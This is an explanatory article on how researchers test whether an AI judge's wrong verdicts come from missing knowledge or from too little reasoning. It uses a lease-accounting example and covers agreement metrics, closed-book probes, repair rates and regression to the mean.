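# How experiments tell whether an AI judge erred from missing knowledge or too little thinking

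## AI judges and two explanations for their mistakes

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades another model's answer. It reads a question and a candidate answer, then returns a verdict such as "correct", "incorrect" or "A is better". Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

The method spread because the alternatives are poor. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Older automatic measures count the words that an output shares with a model text, which costs almost nothing but fails when a question has many acceptable answers. An AI judge can grade free text and is much faster than a person. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use AI judges' verdicts to compare models, to filter machine-written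 training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well. Training can therefore pass a judge's mistakes on to the model it grades.

When an AI judge gives a wrong verdict, the two most obvious explanations are that it lacked a fact on which the verdict depended, or that it had everything it needed but did not think the matter through. The wrong verdict looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, so researchers have designed several kinds of experiment to tell them apart.

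### What the judge receives and returns

You et al. write the basic set-up as a function, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing to grade, *C* is the context that comes with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge can't look anything up in this set-up, so it has only *x*, *C* and whatever it retained from training.

The context contains the instructions and often a list of criteria. It may also contain a reference answer, which the judge compares other answers against. Reference answers are usually right, but a judge given a faulty one may mark good answers down.

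In single grading, the judge sees one candidate answer and rules on it. In pairwise grading, it sees two and picks the better one, but many judges favour an answer because it comes first or second. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) says the usual precaution is to run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

The judge may reason before it gives a verdict. The explanation or visible reasoning it writes with the verdict is its rationale, and the amount of reasoning text it may produce before answering is its thinking budget. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and required them to return "correct" or "incorrect". In one condition, the judges had 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for a one-word verdict.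 In the other, they had 8,192 tokens and reasoned step by step before answering. Other experimenters set the budget with an effort level, or with a switch that turns a model's reasoning mode on and off.

### Counting the mistakes

Experimenters score a judge by comparing its verdicts with ones they trust, which usually come from human graders or, where answers have a fixed form, from a program. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the trusted ones. It doesn't distinguish passing a wrong answer (a false positive) from failing a right one (a false negative), though most users would want to. The false positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of all right answers that it fails.

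In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, an AI judge and human raters graded the same answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The results provide real numbers for a calculation. Each cell gives a percentage of all cases.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
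| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the humans in 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of cases. Its false positive rate was 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%, and its false negative rate was 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. It was much more likely to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one, a difference that the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

Raw agreement has a second weakness. Two graders who hand out labels at random will still agree part of the time, and more often if one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

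κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. In the statute example, both graders would choose "correct" by chance in 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of cases and "incorrect" in 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

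Published rates of agreement between AI judges and humans vary a good deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. *CheckerBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a recent model, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.67% of judgments about code-checking tools. Agreement by chance would have been 50.6%, so kappa was 0.852.

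Kappa also misleads when one label is rare. Suppose a judge and a human each flag 2 answers out of 100, but not the same 2. They agree on 96 answers, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so kappa is −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, one judge's kappa fell just below zero on two very rare kinds of violation, although raw agreement was high.

The two error rates show whether a judge tends to be too harsh or too lenient, but not why it errs. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, includes a manual review of two judges' errors. The judges erred on 5.0% and 6.2% of the questions, so they looked about equally accurate. But among the errors that changed a right-or-wrong decision, 63.8% of the first judge's were too harsh and 76.6% of the second's were too lenient.

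### One lease and two wrong answers

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with a finance question, adapted here. A company leases telephones for its sales staff for two years from 1 April. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each of the two years, a total of $21,000, and uses every simplification the accounting rules offer for leases. What expense does it report for the year to 31 December?

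The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* normally requires a company that leases an item to record two things on its balance sheet: the right to use the item as an asset, and the payments still to come as a liability. For low-value items, such as telephones (one of the standard's own examples), the company may instead charge the payments as an expense, ordinarily in equal amounts over the lease. Because this simplified treatment is optional, the question has to state that the company uses it. Otherwise, the balance-sheet treatment would be a legitimate answer.

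Nine of the lease's 24 months fall in the year, so the expense is $21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875.

Suppose two models get the answer wrong. The first applies the simplified treatment but counts twelve months instead of nine, and gets $10,500. The second puts the lease on the balance sheet because it does not know about the simplified treatment for low-value assets. It calculates depreciation on the asset and interest on the liability without error, and reports a total of roughly $8,000 at a borrowing rate of 5%.

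A judge passes both answers. It may pass the twelve-month answer because it did not check the dates, even though the question gives the starting date and the judge may know the lease rules. It passes the balance-sheet answer because it does not know a provision of the standard, which the question does not supply. Checking the depreciation and interest line by line would not reveal the mistake, because those calculations are correct. Each verdict counts as one false positive, so swapping one for the other would not change the judge's accuracy, false positive rate or kappa.

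Sorting the errors by direction does not separate the two explanations either. A judge that has never met the exemption may fail the correct answer of $7,875 for leaving out the asset, and a careless judge may fail it for seeming to leave out three months. In pairwise grading, a judge that sees $7,875 beside $10,500 may notice that the first is three quarters of the second, which points to the month count. If $7,875 is paired with the balance-sheet answer instead, the judge has to choose between two accounting treatments, and counting months does not help it choose.

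Each answer in the lease example makes one cause more likely, but establishing the cause for a particular judge requires an experiment. A judge might accept the twelve-month answer because it had learned, incorrectly, that a lease always carries a full year's charge in its first year. It might accept the balance-sheet answer even though the exemption was in its training data, because it didn't apply the rule.

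Some wrong verdicts come from neither missing knowledge nor too little thinking. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors, in which a judge misestimates an answer's quality because of limited knowledge or reasoning, from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality sways it, such as length, a confident tone or the order of the answers. The researchers criticize earlier benchmarks for mixing the two and classifying some failures of knowledge as biases, but their own error category still combines missing knowledge with poor reasoning. A judge may also apply a different standard from a human's. In the statute study, the judge sometimes failed answers that were factually consistent but short on detail, which a human rater would have passed. Such a judge may know the law and have read the answer carefully, but require more detail.

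### Why the cause matters

When an AI judge keeps passing bad answers, the right fix depends on the cause. If the judge lacks facts, the team using it can put them into the prompt, connect the judge to a search engine or switch to a more knowledgeable model. If the judge has the facts but does not work through them, a larger thinking budget is the obvious fix to try. The wrong fix costs money and leaves the errors in place. In a case similar to one that You and colleagues raise, a judge cannot work out a drug's current prescribing information by thinking longer if that information is neither in the prompt nor in what the model learned.

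Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that using a better judge did little to make up for missing information. They asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, to find unsupported claims with and without the source text that the claims had to be consistent with. They scored the judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the source scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The judges here lacked a particular document, which is a more extreme gap in knowledge than lacking an accounting rule that a model might well have learned. The difference in scores therefore probably overstates how much supplying a fact would help on an ordinary question.

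Search can help with ordinary questions as well. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let judges withhold a verdict when unsure and required that at most 20% of the remaining verdicts be wrong. On one set of factual questions, a small judge working from memory could return a verdict on only 7% of the answers under that limit. Adding web search as a second step raised this to 82%. They warn against concluding that the judge lacked knowledge about the other answers, because it may have had the knowledge but too little confidence in it, and search raised that confidence.

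*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and coding. On questions of knowledge and safety, it helped little and sometimes made the judgments worse, while still using more tokens. This would make sense if many errors in mathematics come from unchecked steps and many errors on factual questions come from missing facts, but averages over whole subjects cannot show the cause of any single error.

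Researchers have tested the cause more directly in several ways. In a closed-book probe, they ask the judge the underlying question, such as whether a company may treat a telephone lease as a plain expense, without giving it documents, search or a reference answer. Others add the missing fact to the judge's prompt and count how many wrong verdicts become right. Some keep the information the same and raise the thinking budget. A fuller design varies both, so the judge grades the balance-sheet answer with and without the rule, on both a small and a large budget. Researchers can also write wrong answers whose flaws have a known source, such as a miscounted month or an unfamiliar rule. Or annotators can read the judge's rationales and mark where each one went wrong.

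## What counts as a knowledge error or a deliberation error

An experimenter can test why a judge erred by changing one thing, running the judge again and seeing whether the verdict changes, so it makes sense to define each kind of error by what would correct it. A knowledge error is a wrong verdict that would be corrected by giving the judge a missing fact while keeping the amount of thinking the same. A deliberation error is a wrong verdict that would be corrected by more thinking, without new information.

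### Two effects on one item

Judges don't always return the same verdict when they grade the same answer twice, so the definitions work better with probabilities. Take one item, meaning one question with one candidate answer, and let *p*(*f*, *t*) be the probability that the judge gives the right verdict on it. The value of *f* is 1 if the experimenter supplies the needed fact and 0 if not. The value of *t* is 1 if the judge may think for longer and 0 if not. Then:

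effect of the fact = *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0)

effect of thinking = *p*(0, 1) − *p*(0, 0)

In the lease example, the judge needs to know the IFRS Foundation's rule that lets a company spread the payments for a low-value item over the lease as an expense. Both wrong answers should get the verdict "incorrect". The invented probabilities below show what the two kinds of error would look like.

| Candidate answer | *p*(0, 0) | *p*(1, 0) | *p*(0, 1) | Effect of the fact | Effect of thinking |
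|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months instead of nine ($10,500) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.70 |
| Balance-sheet treatment (about $8,000) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.75 | +0.05 |

This judge makes a deliberation error on the twelve-month answer and a knowledge error on the balance-sheet answer. The remedy for each error also helps a little with the other. Giving the judge a rule about spreading payments over the lease may lead it to look at the dates, and letting it think longer may occasionally help it find the exemption.

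Both effects depend on what the experimenter adds. The statement "the expense for the year is $7,875" is a fact that would correct both verdicts, but it gives the judge the result of the reasoning as well as the rule. A fair test of missing knowledge supplies the general rule and leaves the judge to apply it. Similarly, an error that remains with a budget of 500 tokens may disappear with 5,000, so "deliberation error" always means an error that some particular amount of extra thinking would correct.

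*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines the effect of an intervention in nearly the same way, as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, averaged over a set of items. An error rate is one minus the probability of being right, so for a supplied fact this is the average of *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0). A rule that corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others has an average effect of zero, even though it changed twenty verdicts. According to the paper, a positive effect also doesn't mean that the altered part of the system is the only root cause, because the parts interact.

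The same logic can test a single step of reasoning. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), researchers took a model's written reasoning, removed or softened a faulty step, and gave the edited text back to the same model with its thinking mode off. If the translation changed, the step had influenced it.

### Errors with two remedies and errors that need both

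Suppose a third model makes both mistakes. It puts the lease on the balance sheet and also charges twelve months of depreciation and interest, which comes to roughly $10,700. A hurried judge that doesn't know the exemption accepts the answer. If the experimenter supplies the rule, the judge sees that the accounting treatment is wrong. If the judge gets more time instead, it notices the extra three months. Either change corrects the verdict, so the mistake is both a knowledge error and a deliberation error. Because the two labels overlap, a study could correctly report that 60% of a judge's mistakes were knowledge errors and 60% were deliberation errors.

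The reverse can happen when the candidate answer is right. Suppose the same judge sees $7,875 and fails it. With the rule but no extra thinking, it still counts twelve months, gets $10,500 and fails the answer again. With extra thinking but no rule, it correctly counts nine months but uses the balance-sheet treatment, gets about $8,000 and still fails the answer. It would pass the answer only if it had both the rule and extra thinking. An experimenter who tries one remedy at a time would measure two effects near zero and might conclude that neither knowledge nor thinking matters. To find such cases, researchers also have to estimate *p*(1, 1) by varying facts and thinking in the same experiment.

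A judge needs to find only one flaw to fail an answer, but it has to get every step right to confirm a correct one. All else being equal, more knowledge or more thinking alone is therefore more likely to be enough to fix the error when a judge wrongly passes an answer. When it wrongly fails one, it is more likely to need both.

### Lacking a fact and benefiting from it

A judge can lack a fact even if supplying it wouldn't correct the verdict, and supplying a fact can correct the verdict even if the judge already learned it in training. The difference *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0) measures only the effect of adding the fact to the prompt.

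A judge may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in at least one of two prompts built from the original source text. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it that differ in wording and direction. In one of their examples, a model can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

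If a judge has this trouble with the lease exemption, stating the rule will correct its verdict even though it had already learned the rule. This is still a knowledge error by the definition. It may also be a deliberation error, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking often recovers such facts.

Some of these failures come from neither missing knowledge nor too little thinking. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small models each trivia question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as not knowing it if it was never right, and excluded the cases in between. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding a story about students who only needed to pass a test, or by putting other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Depending on the model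 and the prompt, a model then gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions whose answers it had known.

Next, the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any errors in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the wrong answers where the models had known the right one, but no more than about 3% where they hadn't. The instruction supplied no missing facts, and the five-token limit on answers left the models almost no room to think. The instruction worked because the models already had the knowledge and the earlier prompt had interfered with it. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a judge's prompt could interfere with its knowledge in the same way.

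A judge can also work out a fact it never learned. For example, it might not have learned that telephones count as low-value items, but have learned that the exemption covers cheap items and that telephones are cheap. Extra thinking would then correct the verdict, so this is a deliberation error even though the judge lacked the fact. Calderon and colleagues call this profile "inference without encoding" and consider it less reliable than recall, because the answer may be an educated guess. They measure encoding with thinking turned off to separate inference from recall.

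False beliefs cause the opposite problem. A judge that has learned that every lease carries a full year's charge in its first year may stick to that belief even when the prompt states the correct rule, whereas a judge that simply doesn't know the rule has no conflicting belief. If the judge sticks to its belief, supplying the rule has no effect, so the mistake isn't a knowledge error by the definition, even though the belief is false. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) makes this conflict explicit in its set-up, where an ideal judge grades against the reference answer it receives, whatever it would have answered itself. An experimenter who finds that supplying a fact has no effect therefore can't conclude that the judge already knew it.

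A missing procedure is harder to classify. A judge might know the lease rule and read the dates correctly, but not know how to divide a charge between two accounting years. This looks like a lack of know-how rather than factual knowledge, but in an experiment it counts as a knowledge error because the prompt can supply the procedure in a sentence ("multiply the total by the months that fall in the year and divide by the months in the lease"). The judge must still carry out the procedure, which may take a larger thinking budget.

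Testing facts and procedures separately is still worthwhile. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) did this with exam questions that small models had answered wrongly. The experimenters gave the models instructions containing background knowledge, a procedure, a list of common mistakes or all three, and also tried having them deliberate more. On questions that a model always got wrong, background knowledge was the only part of the instructions that helped, and more deliberation did not. The models still got most of those questions wrong under every intervention. The most useful part of the instructions varied with the task. A medical exam question often depends on one fact, while a mathematical word problem usually requires the model to apply a procedure it already knows to new numbers.

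### Causes that neither remedy addresses

A judge may respond to how an answer is written instead of what it argues. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this in mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong. Eight openly available models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, solved problems from three datasets ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge reasoned about two solutions and decided whether both, neither, only the first, or only the second was correct. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders.

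The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on school problems and 61% on competition problems. But when only one solution was correct, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the correct one. On competition problems that the fairly strong Qwen 2.5 14B solved and the tiny Gemma 2 2B did not, the judge was right 95% of the time. On school problems where Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, the judge was right only 15% of the time, though there were just 20 such cases.

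Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models write in a more convincing style. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of the four largest judges from features of the two solutions. Some classifiers used only which words appeared in the solutions, and others used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb and a preposition. The classifiers correctly predicted roughly 70% to 75% of the verdicts. The judges answered "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases, so always predicting that verdict would have been right equally often. The best classifier for each judge beat this baseline by about 19 to 26 percentage points.

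The researchers concluded that the judges decided largely independently of the reasoning in the solutions, but the result does not fully support this conclusion. If correct solutions tend to differ in style from incorrect ones, a classifier could partly predict the verdicts of even a perfect judge that ignored style. Easy problems may also produce pairs of short, simply worded solutions that are usually both right. And the same solution appeared in many pairs, so unless the researchers kept all the pairs for each problem together when they divided the data, the classifiers may have been tested on solutions from their training data.

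Another possible explanation for the judge's poor record when a weak model beats a strong one is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the strong model. In that case, the cause could still be missing knowledge or too little thinking. A direct test would be to rewrite a solution in a different style without changing the mathematics and see whether the verdict changes.

Judges can also misread the grading criteria, as the AI judge in *Beyond Case Law* may have done when it gave failing grades to accurate but brief answers. Two human raters who graded the answers independently agreed closely (kappa was 0.88), so the humans at least shared a standard. Telling the judge in the prompt that brief answers are acceptable might correct its verdicts. That instruction adds information about the task, not the law, so an experimenter who counted it as a missing fact would wrongly conclude that the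 judge lacked legal knowledge.

Position bias is another such cause, and its strength varies by judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

Finally, some verdicts change for no visible reason. A model's temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of words. When developers set it to 0, the model should in principle give the same output every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

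In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs gave different verdicts on the same item about 5% of the time. Most of these disagreements came from a minority of items, on which runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud services batch requests, but did not isolate the cause.

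Yagubyan's judges varied more. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict on the question, and on one reasoning question 56% did. Those judges ran at temperature 1 on closely matched answers. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias probably accounts for some of the variation.

An error can result from both random variation and one of the other causes. A judge that lacks a fact may guess, and guess differently from run to run. Supplying the fact might then raise its probability of a right verdict from 0.5 to nearly 1. In that case, missing knowledge explains why the judge was right only half the time, although chance determined which runs went wrong.

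### Why every repair rate needs an unchanged rerun

Researchers usually run the judge once, collect its wrong verdicts, apply a remedy and report the repair rate, which is the share of those verdicts that become right. This procedure makes any remedy, even a useless one, look better than it is.

Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of grading each of certain items correctly, and an experimenter selects the ones it got wrong on a first run. On a second run, the judge will get about half of them right even if nothing has changed. If the experimenter adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt before the second run, that sentence will seem to have fixed half of the errors.

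The size of the problem depends on the mix of items. Imagine 1,000 items, of which the judge always gets 860 right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets the other 80 right half the time. The first run produces about 60 + 40 = 100 wrong verdicts. On an unchanged rerun, about 20 of those 100 become right, so the repair rate is 20% with no remedy at all. In general, if item *i* has a probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of a right verdict, the expected repair rate on an unchanged rerun is

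Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Meanwhile, about 20 verdicts that were right the first time become wrong, so the judge's overall accuracy stays at 90%. Experimenters who rerun only the mistakes miss this, but they can catch it by also applying the remedy to a sample of items the judge got right.

Statisticians call the general phenomenon regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains that people enrolled in a health programme because of an extreme measurement will often improve even if the programme has no effect, and that without a comparison group this improvement is easy to mistake for an effect of the programme. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression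 to the mean in social psychology*, warn of the same error in experiments where people rate something twice, which is similar to having a judge grade an answer again.

The remedy is to rerun the same mistakes with nothing changed and compare the two repair rates. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, shows how much difference this makes. Its creators sorted models' wrong answers into three types. Perception errors came from misreading a chemical structure and knowledge gaps from not knowing some chemistry. In attribution errors, the model saw the structure correctly and knew the chemistry but misjudged which feature was mainly responsible for an effect. The researchers then reran the questions with and without help. These are the percentages of wrong answers that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, corrected:

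| Type of error | Help supplied | Unchanged rerun | Rerun with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Description of the structure | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge gap | Chemical knowledge | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| Attribution error | Both | 14.0 | 19.0 |

Chemical knowledge corrected 70% of the knowledge gaps, but about 17% would have been corrected anyway, so the gain was 53 percentage points. For attribution errors, the repair rate was 19%, but 14% of the errors went away with no help, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also included 100 control questions that the models had originally answered correctly.

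The run used to select the items can't serve as the baseline, because the items were selected for the judge's wrong verdicts in that run. Each condition needs fresh runs, preferably several. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly recommends that clinical trials use repeated measurements before treatment begins, or a crossover design, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control at different times. Crossover trials need a gap between the two so that the first doesn't affect the second. Tests of AI judges don't need this gap if each run starts from the same state.

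More runs also give a better estimate of *p*(0, 0) for each item. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs, and 15 on the most variable questions. Tests with extra thinking should also be repeated. *Rethinking LLM Judges* studied judges that graded competition mathematics and found that unconstrained reasoning often made the grades less consistent without significantly changing the judges' performance.

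A stricter definition of repair reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. *Instruction Retrieval* counted a question as fixed only if three fresh answers were all correct. A model that is right half the time passes that test one time in eight, so the researchers compared each intervention with three fresh answers given without help. The strict rule also misses real improvements. If a supplied fact raises a judge's probability of a right verdict from 0.1 to 0.8, all three verdicts will be right only about half the time.

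## Testing what the judge knows without help

An experimenter can test whether a judge lacks a fact with a closed-book probe, in which the judge answers the question itself. The experimenter then separates the questions the judge can answer from those it can't, and checks whether it grades worse on the second group.

### From a wrong answer to a missing fact

The probe has four steps:

1. Ask the judge every question in the grading set, as if it were the student.
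2. Score its answers against trusted ones.
3. Split the grading items by whether the judge answered the question correctly.
4. Compare how well the judge graded other models' answers in the two groups.

In the lease example, the experimenter asks the judge for the year's expense and checks whether it says $7,875. Suppose that a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of items where it could answer the question and 60% where it couldn't. It is tempting to conclude that missing knowledge cost the judge 30 percentage points, but that conclusion depends on several premises:

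- A judge that answers correctly knows the facts the verdict requires.
- A judge that answers wrongly lacks at least one of them.
- A judge has the same knowledge available when it grades as when it answers.
- The two groups of items are otherwise equally hard to grade.

All of these can be false. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the probe on a large scale in *Do Before You Judge* and found that the two groups differed in a way that inflated the result.

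### Eleven judges answer and grade the same questions

The 11 judges ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to Llama 3.1 405B, a large one from Meta. Three weaker models wrote the candidate answers. The 21 tasks were 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro (a set of multiple-choice exam questions), three sets of school mathematics problems and four sets of comparisons between chatbot replies. Each task had 100 questions with three candidate answers each, so every judge graded 300 answers per task. The judges reasoned step by step both when answering and when grading. For exam and mathematics questions, the grading prompt also included an instruction to solve the question before grading the candidate answer.

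The exam questions are more useful here than the chatbot comparisons, which don't really test knowledge. In those comparisons, the judge picked the better of two replies, and its answer counted as right if it matched a human's preference.

Lin and colleagues measured grading with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answers the judge passed that were right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it passed):

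F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a judge, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.75 out of 100 on MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on those it had got wrong. All 11 judges had a gap in the same direction on MMLU-Pro, ranging from 32 to 56 points.

Much of the gap comes from the candidate answers. Questions that one model can answer tend to be easy for other models too, so most of the answers in the first group are right and most in the second are wrong. F1 doesn't count wrong answers that the judge correctly rejects, so it favours the group with more right answers. A judge that passes every answer without reading any has a precision of *s*, the share of answers that are right, and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*s*/(1 + *s*).

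The invented results below come close to those for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Judge's own answer | Candidate answer | Items | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| Right | Wrong | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 250 | 75 (30%) |

This judge has an F1 of 88 on questions it answered correctly and 30 on the rest, a gap of 58 points. A judge that passed every answer would score 78 and 29 on the same items, a gap of about 50 points, even though its verdicts didn't depend on knowledge. A fairer comparison looks at right and wrong candidate answers separately. On questions it could answer, the judge in the table gave correct verdicts more often, by 16 percentage points for right candidate answers and 30 points for wrong ones.

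Real judges tend to pass too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. Lin and colleagues divided the items into the four groups shown in the table. The judges did best when the candidate answer was right, even if their own answer had been wrong. When their own answer had been right and the candidate answer was wrong, they scored only 0.46 to 0.75 out of 1 on MMLU-Pro. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors, because the judges had already answered the same questions correctly.

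### Holding the candidate answer's correctness fixed

To remove the influence of the candidate answers, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each item, let *G* be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, *J* be 1 if its verdict was right, and *A* be 1 if the candidate answer was right. Each variable is otherwise 0. Writing *r*<sub>GJ</sub> for the ordinary correlation between *G* and *J*, and likewise for the other pairs, the partial correlation is

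*r*<sub>GJ|A</sub> = (*r*<sub>GJ</sub> − *r*<sub>GA</sub> *r*<sub>JA</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>GA</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>JA</sub>²))

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation between answering and grading that the candidate answer's correctness accounts for. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. In the invented example, *r*<sub>GJ</sub> is 0.45, *r*<sub>GA</sub> is 0.44 and *r*<sub>JA</sub> is 0.54. The partial correlation is therefore (0.45 − 0.44 × 0.54) / √((1 − 0.44²)(1 − 0.54²)), or about 0.28.

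For the 11 judges on three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Llama 3.1 405B's partial correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.28, the same as in the invented example, where the judge catches wrong answers twice as often when it can answer the question itself. So a correlation that looks weak on the usual scale can accompany a large difference in error rates. The partial correlation also combines the effects on right and wrong candidate answers into one number. Some of the 33 values are based on very few items, because the better judges made almost no mistakes on school mathematics. On one set of problems outside the 33, Mistral Medium 3 answered everything correctly, so no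 correlation could be computed.

Other evidence points to a real link between whether a judge can answer a question and how well it grades answers to that question. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with human experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.46 on finance and reasoning questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it hadn't.

### Giving judges their own answers

Lin and colleagues then put each judge's own earlier answer into its grading prompt as a reference answer. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5.

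Part of this rise in correlation is automatic. A judge that only compares the candidate answer with its own will give the right verdict whenever its own answer was right, and will fail every right candidate answer whenever its own was wrong.

On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the candidate hadn't, the scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 when the judge saw its own answer as a reference. The reference gave the judge no new information, so without it the judge had passed wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly.

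These may have been deliberation errors, because a judge that solves the question separately and then grades does more thinking in total. But solving the question first also meant that the judge worked without seeing the candidate answer, which may have misled it in ordinary grading. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could give the judge the same amount of extra thinking while showing it the candidate answer.

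Using the judge's own answer as a reference made the grading worse when that answer was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, this method beat ordinary grading only for judges that could correctly answer more than about half of the questions themselves.

### Failing a question without lacking a fact

A judge that answers the lease question with $10,500 has failed the probe, but it may know the lease rules and have miscounted the months. Any question that takes several steps has the same problem, most obviously in mathematics.

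In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) ran a version of the probe on GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each model attempted 400 school problems and 400 harder competition problems. It also read someone else's step-by-step solution to each problem and had to name the first wrong step, or report that there wasn't one. The table gives the percentage of solutions each model assessed correctly.

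| Model and problems | Model had solved the problem | Model had not solved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5, school | 50.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4, competition | 61.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5, competition | 70.5 | 24.6 |

School arithmetic requires hardly any facts that GPT-5 could lack, yet the gaps of 34 to 46 percentage points look like those experimenters find on factual questions. A gap of this kind is therefore not evidence of missing facts.

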